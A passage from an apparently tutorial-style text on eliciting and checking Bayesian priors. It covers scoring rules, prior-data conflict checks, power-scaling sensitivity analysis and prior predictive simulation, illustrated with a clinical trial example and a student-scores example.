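Mikkola and colleagues suspect that validity (or faithfulness) is the hardest of these to assess. Asking the doctor whether she accepts the prior helps, but the biases that distorted her answers may also distort her judgment of the prior. The time she takes is a poor measure of effort, since an expert who finds the questions exhausting may rush through them.

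Coherence is easier to check. If the doctor gives a 40% chance that the response rate is below 0.28 but a 33% chance that it is below 0.30, at least one answer must be wrong. But coherent answers don't show that the prior is reasonable. The clinician in section 4 was perfectly coherent in answering "no change" regardless of the data.

The facilitator can also ask a question whose answer he didn't use in the fit. After fitting Beta(7, 13) to the doctor's quartiles, he might ask how likely the response rate is to be above 0.5. The prior implies 8%. If she says 20%, then either this answer or the quartiles are inaccurate, or her belief isn't a beta distribution. He can refit the prior to include the new answer, but he then needs another question to test the new fit.

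Repeating the elicitation a few weeks later tests reliability. The facilitator should compare the two priors as well as the answers, because a small change in an answer can change the prior a lot. In section 2, moving the upper quartile from 0.42 to 0.48 halved the weight of the prior. A gap of a few weeks is a compromise, because the doctor may still remember her answers after a day and may have learned something new after a year.

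None of these tests compares the prior with a known belief. Mikkola and colleagues suggest creating one by training people on data from a known model and prior, much as Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment did with a sample of numbers. For example, researchers could show participants the response rates at 100 hospitals, drawn from Beta(7, 13), and then check whether a method recovers that distribution when it asks about the rate at another hospital. If it doesn't, the participants may have learned the distribution badly or the method may have distorted what they learned. The design is therefore better for comparing methods than for judging a single one, since researchers can give every group the same training. Few studies have compared several methods, and the field has no standard datasets for doing so, as machine learning has for comparing algorithms.

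### Scoring the expert's probabilities

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an observed result into a number. The rule is proper if the expert gets her best expected score by stating what she really believes.

Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero, for someone who was certain and right. If the doctor believes that the next patient has a 35% chance of responding but states a probability q, her expected score is

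0.35 × ln(q) + 0.65 × ln(1 − q)

Her expected score is −0.647 if she states 0.35, −0.693 if she states 0.5 and −0.708 if she states 0.2. Its slope, 0.35/q − 0.65/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.35, so she does best by stating what she believes. A simpler rule that scored her by the probability she gave to the actual outcome would not be proper, because her expected score would be 0.35q + 0.65(1 − q), which is highest when she claims that the patient has no chance of responding.

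The rule also works for a whole distribution. The table scores three priors on the number of responders among 20 patients:

| Prior | Probability of 7 | Score if 7 respond | Probability of 17 | Score if 17 respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(7, 13), the doctor's | 12.9% | −2.04 | 0.07% | −7.31 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 4.8% | −3.04 | 4.8% | −3.04 |
| Beta(13, 7), the typing error | 2.0% | −3.92 | 6.3% | −2.76 |

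A single score depends heavily on luck. Suppose the doctor is exactly right that the response rates of treatments like this one follow Beta(7, 13). A flat prior would still score better than hers in about one trial in eight. An overconfident colleague with the prior Beta(70, 130) would beat her in 59% of trials, because his narrower prior scores better whenever between five and nine patients respond. Her advantage appears only over many trials, because he occasionally scores far worse than she does. One trial therefore can't show that she was well calibrated or that he wasn't.

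Cooke's method gets round this by asking each expert about several quantities whose true values are known, usually by requesting a few quantiles for each. If the doctor gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside its range. A well-calibrated expert would have four or more outside only about 1.3% of the time. Cooke's accuracy score is a probability of this kind, calculated from all the ranges between the stated quantiles. He multiplies it by a measure of how informative the answers are, because anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges.

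Practitioners of the method have reported results for 320 experts in 33 studies since 2006. The accuracy score was below 0.05 for 227 of them, and below 0.005 for half. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, though 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score.

The questions have to come from the expert's own field. In an early study by Cooke and colleagues, experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well on questions outside their field, but the experienced ones did much better on questions within it. For the doctor, suitable questions might concern the results of recent trials she hasn't read about. Test questions are harder to find for the teacher in example B, because nobody observes a slope. A facilitator could score her predictions of exam results, but predicting them well doesn't guarantee a good prior on β.

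When scores are poor, the facilitator also has to choose between a prior that predicts well and one that is faithful to the expert's belief. If the doctor's 90% ranges have missed the true value four times out of ten, the facilitator could make her prior wider. The new prior would probably predict better, but it would no longer express her belief. Someone deciding whether to fund the treatment has good reason to prefer the wider prior, but a researcher who wants to know how the trial should change this doctor's opinion does not.

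### Checking the prior against the data

Once the trial is over, the analyst can check for prior-data conflict, which occurs when the data support parameter values to which the prior gave little probability. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, compare the data with the prior predictive distribution. They add up the probabilities of all results that were no more likely than the one observed. For 17 responders, these are the counts from 17 to 20, which gives the 0.0009 mentioned at the start. (No responders at all had a probability of 0.3%, so that result would have been less surprising.)

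The check uses only the number of responders. Given that 17 of 20 patients responded, every order of results is equally likely under the data model, whatever the response rate, so the order is not evidence for or against the prior. But if the three patients who didn't respond had come one after another, which happens by chance only 1.6% of the time, the analyst might doubt the data model's assumption that patients respond independently. Evans and Moshonov would check for such problems first, since checking the prior makes no sense if the data model is wrong.

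Vaguer priors are less likely to conflict with the data:

| Prior | Check for 17 of 20 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(7, 13) | 0.0009 | 0.60 |
| Beta(1.75, 3.25) | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 0.82 |

The flat prior makes every count equally likely, so no result can conflict with it. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a prior is reasonable. The flat prior in the study of attractive parents could not conflict with the data either, yet it led to an absurd conclusion.

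A conflict may be unimportant if there are enough data. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the posterior with the one from a non-informative prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. In this trial, the most probable response rate is 0.61 with the doctor's prior and 0.85 with the flat one, which is a large difference. If 85% of patients continued to respond, the difference would shrink to 5 percentage points after 168 patients. After 342 patients, it could not exceed 5 points whatever the results.

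Statisticians have proposed several other checks, though *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) expresses doubt that there is a definitive one. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016), for example, bases its check on how far the data move the posterior from the prior. According to *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022), one weakness of Evans and Moshonov's check is that its result can depend on how the analyst expresses the summary of the data. This isn't a problem for counts, but for a continuous quantity, such as an average length of stay, the check can give different answers in days and in logarithms of days.

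Penn's software, bayprior, reports five measures of conflict for a single parameter. By default it treats both the prior and the information in the data as normal distributions, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and calculates

z = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here z is 3.8. The first measure is the probability of a z at least this far from zero, and the second is the same probability on a logarithmic scale. The third, a "surprise index", measures the distance between the means, and the last two describe how much the distributions differ or overlap. Penn warns that the five measures are not independent evidence, since all depend on the distance between the same two means. The measures are even more redundant in the paper's examples. Penn defines the surprise index as the distance in prior standard deviations, which would be 1.0 in the first example, but the reported value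 is 0.786, the same as z in that example.

The normal approximation is also rough for a result this extreme. It gives 17 responders a probability of 0.00014, about a sixth of the exact figure. Both calculations lead to the same conclusion here, but an analyst with a beta prior and a count of responders can select the exact one in the software.

### How much the conclusion depends on the prior

The choice of prior matters more when the prior conflicts with the data. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) notes that even a type of inference proved to be optimally robust to the prior loses its robustness under such conflict. Analysts can test how much a result depends on the prior by making the prior a little stronger or weaker.

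*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) does this by raising the prior to a power. A power of 2 doubles the information in the doctor's prior. Relative to a flat distribution, her prior is equivalent to 6 responders among 18 patients, so doubling it gives 12 among 36, or Beta(13, 25). A power of one half gives Beta(4, 7). Applying the same powers to the data model is roughly like doubling or halving the number of patients.

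| Change | Posterior mean if 7 of 20 respond | Posterior mean if 17 of 20 respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Prior halved | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Prior doubled | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Data halved | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Data doubled | 0.35 | 0.68 |

With seven responders, the estimate barely changes. With 17, strengthening the prior lowers the estimate and strengthening the data raises it, which is typical of a conflict between prior and data.

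In practice, Kallioinen and colleagues use powers very close to 1. Their software reweights simulated draws from the existing posterior, so the analyst doesn't have to fit the model again. It then measures how quickly the posterior changes and flags values above 0.05. For a normal posterior, a value of 0.05 means roughly that doubling the prior's strength would move the mean by 0.3 standard deviations. In the trial with 17 responders, doubling it moves the mean by about 1.1 standard deviations.

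If the posterior is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the data, the data are probably weak. Kallioinen and colleagues imagine a researcher who expects an event in about one person in 1,000 and observes 100 people without seeing it. The conclusion depends mostly on the prior, but this doesn't mean anything is wrong with the prior.

The method works best at catching priors that influence the estimate more than intended. In one case study, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The results looked fine, but the software flagged the coefficient for wrist circumference. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a plausible effect per centimetre is larger, and the prior had pulled the estimate towards zero without the researchers intending it. After they rescaled the priors, the estimate went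 from −1.45 to −1.86. They add that changing the prior might have been wrong if someone had based it on real knowledge.

Power-scaling also has limitations. It leaves a flat prior unchanged, and it can't shift a prior's location without also changing its shape. A very strong prior can even hide its conflict with the data. When Kallioinen and colleagues simulated increasingly severe conflicts, the posterior eventually became less sensitive to the data because the prior had begun to dominate, which makes the data look weak.

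### What a conflict shows

The 17 responders show that something unexpected happened, but there are several possible explanations:

- The elicitation went wrong. The doctor may have misunderstood a question, or the facilitator may have made a mistake in the fit.
- The doctor was wrong. The prior expressed her belief accurately, but the treatment works better than she thought.
- The data model is wrong. Suppose the patients were on four wards of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between the results of patients on the same ward. The standard deviation of her prediction should then have been 3.7 instead of 2.9, and 17 responders would be less surprising.
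- The data are wrong. If someone recorded responders as non-responders and vice versa, only three patients responded, which the prior made quite possible.
- It was chance. Even a prior that is both faithful and accurate will sometimes meet a surprising result. With a threshold of 0.05, the exact check would flag Beta(7, 13) whenever there were fewer than two responders or more than 13, which the prior itself expects 3.6% of the time.

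The analyst can't determine from the count alone which explanation is right. To find out whether the elicitation failed, he needs evidence of what the doctor believed before the trial. If she had said then that 17 responders would astonish her, the surprise is a sign that the prior represented her well. Her later recollections are less useful because she knows the result.

Some priors are meant to conflict with promising results. In Penn's case study, 18 of 40 patients responded, and the software reported a mild conflict with a sceptical prior centred on a response rate of 20%. Penn had included that prior as a stress test, so the conflict was no reason to replace it.

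Changing the prior to agree with the data is usually a mistake. If the analyst replaced Beta(7, 13) with Beta(17, 3) because 17 of 20 patients had responded, he would count the same patients twice. Gelman and colleagues say that an analyst who chooses an informative prior after seeing the data must justify it without referring to them. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* proposes moving step by step through a series of weaker priors until the conflict with the data disappears, and argues that the final prior does not strictly depend on the data. That argument seems too generous, since the data determine how many steps the analyst takes.

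Evans and Moshonov prefer to collect more data where possible. They also argue that a prior needs checking even when it honestly expresses someone's belief. The doctor may be entitled to keep her prior, but readers of the analysis need to know that it combines her belief with results that conflict with it.

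## Checking predictions and revising the prior

Before a trial has any patients, the facilitator can't compare the doctor's prior with real data, but he can simulate data from it and ask her what she thinks of them. This is a prior predictive check. Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, credit the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1950 called it the device of imaginary results. It works like this:

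1. Set limits. Before she sees any simulation, the doctor says which results would strike her as absurd. Schad and colleagues call these limits extremity thresholds.
2. Draw a value for every parameter from the prior.
3. Simulate a dataset of the planned size from those values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, storing each dataset with the values that produced it.
5. Show her the datasets and ask which of them could not happen.
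6. Ask what she expected to see but didn't.

In *The virtue of fake universes*, O'Rourke describes each simulated dataset as coming from a universe whose true parameter values we know. The facilitator can therefore also run the planned analysis on a few simulated datasets and see how close its estimates come to the true values.

Step 6 is easy to forget. A prior that is too narrow is harder to spot than one that is too wide, because it produces only believable datasets rather than absurd ones. Under Beta(7, 13), 12 or more of 20 patients respond in 7% of simulated trials, compared with 2.5% under the overconfident Beta(70, 130). In 40 simulated trials, that is about three such trials compared with one, a difference the doctor would probably not notice.

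### A prior that looks harmless

Suppose the analyst models the response rate on the log-odds scale, as logistic regression does, and wants a weak prior. He chooses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, which looks weak because it is wide and centred on even odds.

Rates of 1% and 99% have log-odds of −4.6 and 4.6. Both are less than half a standard deviation from the centre of the prior, so about 65% of its probability lies on rates below 1% or above 99%. The doctor can't see this in the bell curve, but she would see it at once in simulated trials of 20 patients, because in about seven of every ten, either nobody responds or everybody does.

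Repeating the check with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a very different picture. The last row of the table is a normal prior that closely matches the doctor's Beta(7, 13):

| Prior on the log-odds | Probability of a rate below 1% or above 99% | Middle half of the rates | None or all of 20 respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 10) | 65% | 0.1% to 99.9% | 72% |
| Normal(0, 1.5) | 0.2% | 27% to 73% | 6% |
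| Normal(−0.65, 0.48) | Practically zero | 27% to 42% | 0.3% |

The wide prior also gives misleading results in a small trial. If none of the first ten patients responds, the analysis gives a 63% probability that the response rate is below one in a thousand, even though ten patients are too few to show that the rate is so low.

Narrower priors can cause the same trouble when there are many of them. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, simulated 100 yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic regression in which every coefficient had a Normal(0, 1) prior. With two yes-or-no predictors, the share of yes outcomes varied widely from one simulated dataset to the next. With 15 predictors, it was usually close to 0 or 1, because the uncertainties add up. For a patient with all 15 characteristics, the sum of the coefficients has a standard deviation of √15, or 3.9, which puts about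 24% of the probability on rates below 1% or above 99% (leaving out the intercept). To bring the combined standard deviation back to 1.5, each coefficient would need a standard deviation of about 0.39, a value no one would have reason to choose by looking at the coefficients one at a time.

Whether a prediction is absurd depends on the subject. A response rate below 1% would be strange for this treatment but normal for a rare side effect. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt ask whether the prior could generate the kind of data we expect to see, and they point out that a sensible prior for one problem may not be sensible for another.

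### What to show the expert

Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, recommend a "flip book" of simulated datasets for the expert to leaf through. They want the prior to give some probability to datasets that are extreme but plausible and none to datasets that are completely implausible. The second half of that rule is too strict to take literally, because any normal prior has tails, so the practical question is how often absurd data turn up. In their air pollution example, the very wide priors they tried first produced impossible concentrations. The tighter priors that replaced them were far better but still occasionally produced more than 22,000 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, which they call very high.

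The range and tails of the simulated outcomes are the natural place to start, and Xiao and colleagues report that ten of PriorWeaver's 17 users looked there. But a histogram of all the outcomes can look right when the prior is wrong. Suppose the teacher believes that each weekly hour of study adds 2 points and that scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 12. If study hours have a standard deviation of 4, scores overall have a standard deviation of √(8² + 12²), or 14.4. A faulty prior centred on a slope of 3 and a scatter of 8 gives the same result, √(12² + 8²), because the slope is too steep, the scatter is too small, and the two errors cancel.

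Comparing groups of simulated students reveals both faults in the prior. Students who study ten hours average 30 points more than those who don't study, but the teacher expects a difference of 20. Students who study for the same number of hours get scores that are too similar. She should also see the average score of each simulated class. If the averages range from 20 to 110, the problem is uncertainty about the parameters, not the scatter between students.

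Extreme cases within a dataset can show what summaries over everyone hide. Schad and colleagues plotted the largest difference between two conditions for any single participant. *Against Arianism 3* (2019) gives an example from the balloon-pumping task, with priors that were uniform from 0 to 10 on the log-odds scale. Under the model, it was quite likely that a tipsy undergraduate would pump the balloon 90 times in each of 20 trials. A histogram of single trials would show that 90 pumps was common, but the expert would need to look at whole sequences to see that the same person did it every time.

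The type of chart matters too. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that many common displays mislead when their hidden assumptions don't hold. For instance, a smooth curve drawn through the number of responders would spread out the spikes at 0 and 20 that reveal the problem with the Normal(0, 10) prior, while a bar chart would show them.

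### From an implausible outcome back to its cause

When the expert rejects a prediction, the facilitator has to find out what produced it. For example, the teacher's priors from section 3 are an intercept of 40 with a standard deviation of 10, a slope of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a σ of 12. Together they imply that about 22% of students who study 20 hours will score above the maximum of 100.

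For those students, the variance of the predicted score is 10² + (20 × 1)² + 12² = 644. The slope contributes 400 of this, so the facilitator returns to the expert's answer about the slope and asks whether it could really be 4, which would mean an average of 120 for these students. The expert says of course not, and halves the slope's standard deviation.

But he could also have suspected that her beliefs about the intercept and the slope are linked, as in section 6. The two remedies do about equally well on the outcome she rejected:

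| Change | Share above 100 at 20 hours | Standard deviation of the average score at 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 11.2 |
| Slope's standard deviation reduced to 0.5 | 14% | 10.3 |
| Correlation of −0.7 between intercept and slope | 15% | 7.4 |

The picture improved, but he may still have changed the wrong thing. To check, he needs to ask her something he hasn't used yet, such as how precisely she knows the average at five hours (the last column). If she says to within about 7 points, the missing correlation was probably the main problem. If she says 10, it was more likely the slope. He then simulates again, because a change that improves one prediction may make another worse.

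Neither change gets rid of the impossible scores. Even if the teacher knew both the intercept and the slope exactly, the model would still predict scores above 100 for about 5% of these students, because a straight line with normal errors has no upper limit. The facilitator should now change the data model instead of narrowing the prior further.

Schad and colleagues' example shows what happens if the facilitator repairs only one of two faults. They were analysing how long people take to read a word in two kinds of sentence. Their model uses the logarithm of the time in milliseconds, and they began with a Normal(0, 10) prior for the average, chosen as an example of a bad prior. One standard deviation above its centre is 22 seconds for a word, and two is 135 hours. The simulated differences between the sentence types were often more than two seconds, far too much for an experiment of this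 kind.

The size of the simulated differences in milliseconds depends on the prior for the average as well as the prior for the effect, Normal(0, 1), because an effect on a logarithmic scale multiplies the average. Cutting the effect's standard deviation to 0.05 would still allow a difference of 2.2 seconds if the average were 22 seconds, whereas the same effect is only 40 milliseconds if the average is 403 milliseconds. Schad and colleagues changed both priors, setting the one for the average to Normal(6, 0.6), which is centred on 403 milliseconds. They also reduced the variation between people, sentences and single readings. Most simulated averages then fell between 148 and 1,097 milliseconds, and most differences were below 200 milliseconds.

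### Changing parameters or changing cases

An expert who works with cases, as in PriorWeaver, can add or remove students without tracing anything back to a parameter. This is easier to think about, but changing one case can affect the predictions for all the others. Suppose her dataset has 50 students whose hours have a standard deviation of 4 and whose scores scatter around the fitted line by 12 points. If she adds one student who studies eight hours more than average and scores 30 points above the line, the slope rises by about 0.27 and σ rises to about 12.5, which changes the predictions for every other student. A facilitator who changes a parameter at least knows exactly what he has changed. For a teacher working alone, cases are probably still better, as long as she rechecks all the predictions afterwards.

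A facilitator can also combine the two approaches by showing the expert datasets simulated from known parameter values. The expert only has to pick out the plausible datasets, and the facilitator can then use the parameter values that produced them to suggest a prior.

Such a procedure recovers the centre of a belief much better than its width, as Example A shows. Suppose the facilitator starts with a flat prior on θ and simulates thousands of trials with 20 patients, and the doctor keeps every trial with 4 to 10 responders. The response rates behind those trials have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.13, roughly a prior with the weight of 12 patients. If she keeps every trial with 2 to 13 responders, the mean is 0.39 and the weight drops to six. Both ranges are reasonable readings of "believable" for someone whose belief is Beta(7, 13), but neither recovers that belief's weight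 of 20 patients, because a yes-or-no judgement doesn't distinguish results she finds likely from results she can barely accept. The facilitator should therefore get the width from another question.

### Whether her approval means anything

Showing people what a prior predicts may bias their beliefs. A doctor might assume that a program's simulated trials are well founded and adjust her own view towards them. This is anchoring, which a number mentioned in a question can also cause. Sarma and Kay's comparison of displays didn't test whether suggesting a prior shifts people's answers towards it.

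The simplest protection is to have the doctor write down her thresholds and her own predictions before the first simulation. The facilitator can then see whether she later moves away from them, and ask why. He can also run the revision on two different days, starting from a prior that is too wide one day and too narrow the other. If she ends up accepting Beta(7, 13) the first time and Beta(70, 130) the second, her approval didn't determine how wide the prior should be. This matters because, if 5 of 10 patients then respond, the first prior gives an estimate of 0.40 and the second 0.36.

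An expert who revises repeatedly may learn to make the predictions look good rather than to express her beliefs. One PriorWeaver user thought the predicted average score was too low, so he added hardworking students with poor attendance and high scores because this might raise it. He may have believed such students exist, but he gave the average as his reason. A facilitator can discourage this by asking the expert to reconsider her earlier answers rather than adjust the hyperparameters, and by keeping one or two questions out of the revision. If the predictions she has seen improve while those she hasn't seen get worse, she is changing her answers to improve what is displayed.

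The doctor may also have no precise belief to recover, only a vague sense of what is plausible (see section 1). Someone who has never thought about the matter can approve of almost any set of simulations that contains nothing absurd.

### Ruling out extremes

Michael Betancourt, who co-wrote the reading-time paper, advises against trying to elicit everything the expert believes. He recommends that the facilitator ask only where values become extreme, then build a prior that keeps most of its probability inside those limits. People who hesitate to endorse any particular value will often readily reject an absurd one, and experts who disagree about the best guess may still agree about which values are too extreme. The limits can be rough, often to the nearest factor of ten.

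He suggests leaving about 1% of the probability beyond each limit. If the doctor has misjudged the limits, the data can then still move the estimate past them, whereas a hard boundary would hold it at the limit. If the doctor finds response rates below 3% or above 97% absurd, the normal prior that does this on the log-odds scale is Normal(0, 1.5), the second prior in the table above. Limits of 1% and 99% would give a standard deviation of 2.0.

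This is good advice for an analyst who mainly wants to avoid nonsense, and people can supply what it requires, but it discards most of what the doctor knows. Normal(0, 1.5) carries as much information as fewer than three patients, compared with 20 for her prior. If 5 of 10 patients respond, Normal(0, 1.5) gives an estimate of 0.50, the same as without her knowledge. In a small trial, where elicitation is most worthwhile, the facilitator should start with the limits and then ask for quartiles, unless her answers prove too unstable to use.

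### Before the data and after them

All the revisions so far use simulated data. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues note that simulated data lets an analyst refine a model without using the real data more than once. The doctor can change her prior ten times before the trial and the analysis is still sound, as long as each version expresses what she believes and she hasn't seen any results.

Revising the prior becomes a problem once the data arrive. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt imagine a study with an estimate of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.2. The researcher decides that 0.3 makes sense and centres the prior there. If that prior also has a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability that the effect is positive rises from 93% to 98%, although the researcher has learned nothing new. A researcher who finds 0.3 too large could instead centre the prior on −0.3, which would bring the estimate to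 zero.

Checks that use the fitted model also understate any conflict between the prior and the data. A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the posterior and compares them with the data used to fit the model. Under the doctor's prior, the probability of 17 or more responders among 20 patients was 0.09%. After the prior is updated with a result of 17 responders, the probability of 17 or more in a new group of 20 is 3.9%, about 40 times as high. Gabry and colleagues therefore recommend checking features that the model didn't fit directly. Their pollution models had a parameter for the average, so they checked the skewness instead, and the simplest model failed completely.

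Revising the prior after seeing the data is sometimes justified. The facilitator may discover that he typed the hyperparameters in the wrong order, or that the doctor had different patients in mind. The analysis may also turn out to provide almost no information about some parameter, such as how much hospitals differ. Betancourt accepts this as a reason to ask an expert about that parameter, but the answer has to come from what the expert knows, not from what would make the result look better. Ideally, the expert hasn't seen the data. The analyst should report the results under both the old and the new prior.

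### When to stop and what to write down

The doctor can stop revising the prior when the simulations rarely cross the limits she set and include the surprising results she considers possible, and when her answer to a question not used to set the prior roughly agrees with it. Refining the prior further is pointless if it doesn't affect the conclusions. For example, replacing Beta(7, 13) with Beta(8.4, 15.6) changes the estimate after 5 of 10 responders from 0.40 to 0.39. Schad and colleagues likewise say that a standard deviation slightly above or below their choice of 0.6 may work about as well. If there is still no agreement after several rounds, the problem is probably the data model or the questions.

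Mikkola and colleagues observe that practitioners often set and modify priors in a rather ad hoc way, which makes the reasons hard to reconstruct later. The record should contain the expert's original answers, the limits she set beforehand, and every version of the prior, with the simulated result that led to each change. It should also include the priors she rejected and the date anyone involved first saw real data.

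Schad and colleagues suggest that, before a study begins, researchers publicly register their initial model and the summaries they intend to check. They add that a critic can turn an objection into such a summary. For example, someone who suspects that the teacher's prior exaggerates the benefit of study could ask for the simulated difference between students who study ten hours and those who don't study, and anyone with the recorded prior could calculate it.
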